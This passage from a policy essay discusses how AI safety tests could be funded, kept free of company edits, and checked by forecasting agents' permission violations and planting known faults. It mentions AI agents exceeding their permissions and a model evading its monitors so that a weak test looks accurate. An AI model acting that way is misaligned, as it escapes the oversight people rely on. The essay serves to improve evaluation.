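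A mandate could also fund better tests. In June METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. In its review of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary. If public money or a fee on developers funded testers, they could build harder and more realistic tests and publish the results without the company's edits.

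A test that catches half of all dangerous models is well worth running if nobody becomes less careful when the other half pass. It could do harm if executives cut back on monitoring after a pass or a court treats the pass as proof of reasonable care. Legislators could make a failure trigger restrictions but give a pass no legal protection, which would rule out the conclusive presumption that O'Keefe and Frazier discuss.

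### Checking the tests

The most direct way to validate a test is to use it to make predictions and then check them. Before a launch, an evaluator would forecast how many times the model's agents will exceed their permissions per 10,000 real tasks. Three months later, someone would compare the forecast with the logs. Suppose the evaluator uses the test to forecast 5 violations for one model and 50 for another, and the logs show 20 for each. The average forecast was not far off, but the test wrongly predicted a tenfold difference between the models. OpenAI has already tried to forecast misaligned behavior from simulations of its internal coding work. A law could require developers to file such forecasts with a regulator before each launch.

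Researchers can get some answers sooner by running Anthropic's pre-release tests on Mythos 5 and earlier models, then checking whether anything in the scores would have singled out Mythos 5 before July. They can also give a model a known fault and check whether a test detects it, much as Højmark and colleagues did to validate their method.

All of these checks are incomplete. Logs contain only the violations that people or monitors detected, so a model that evades its monitors would make a bad test look accurate. Faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than faults that develop by accident. A test could also be very good at predicting whether models will exceed their permissions for years without anyone learning whether it predicts catastrophes.
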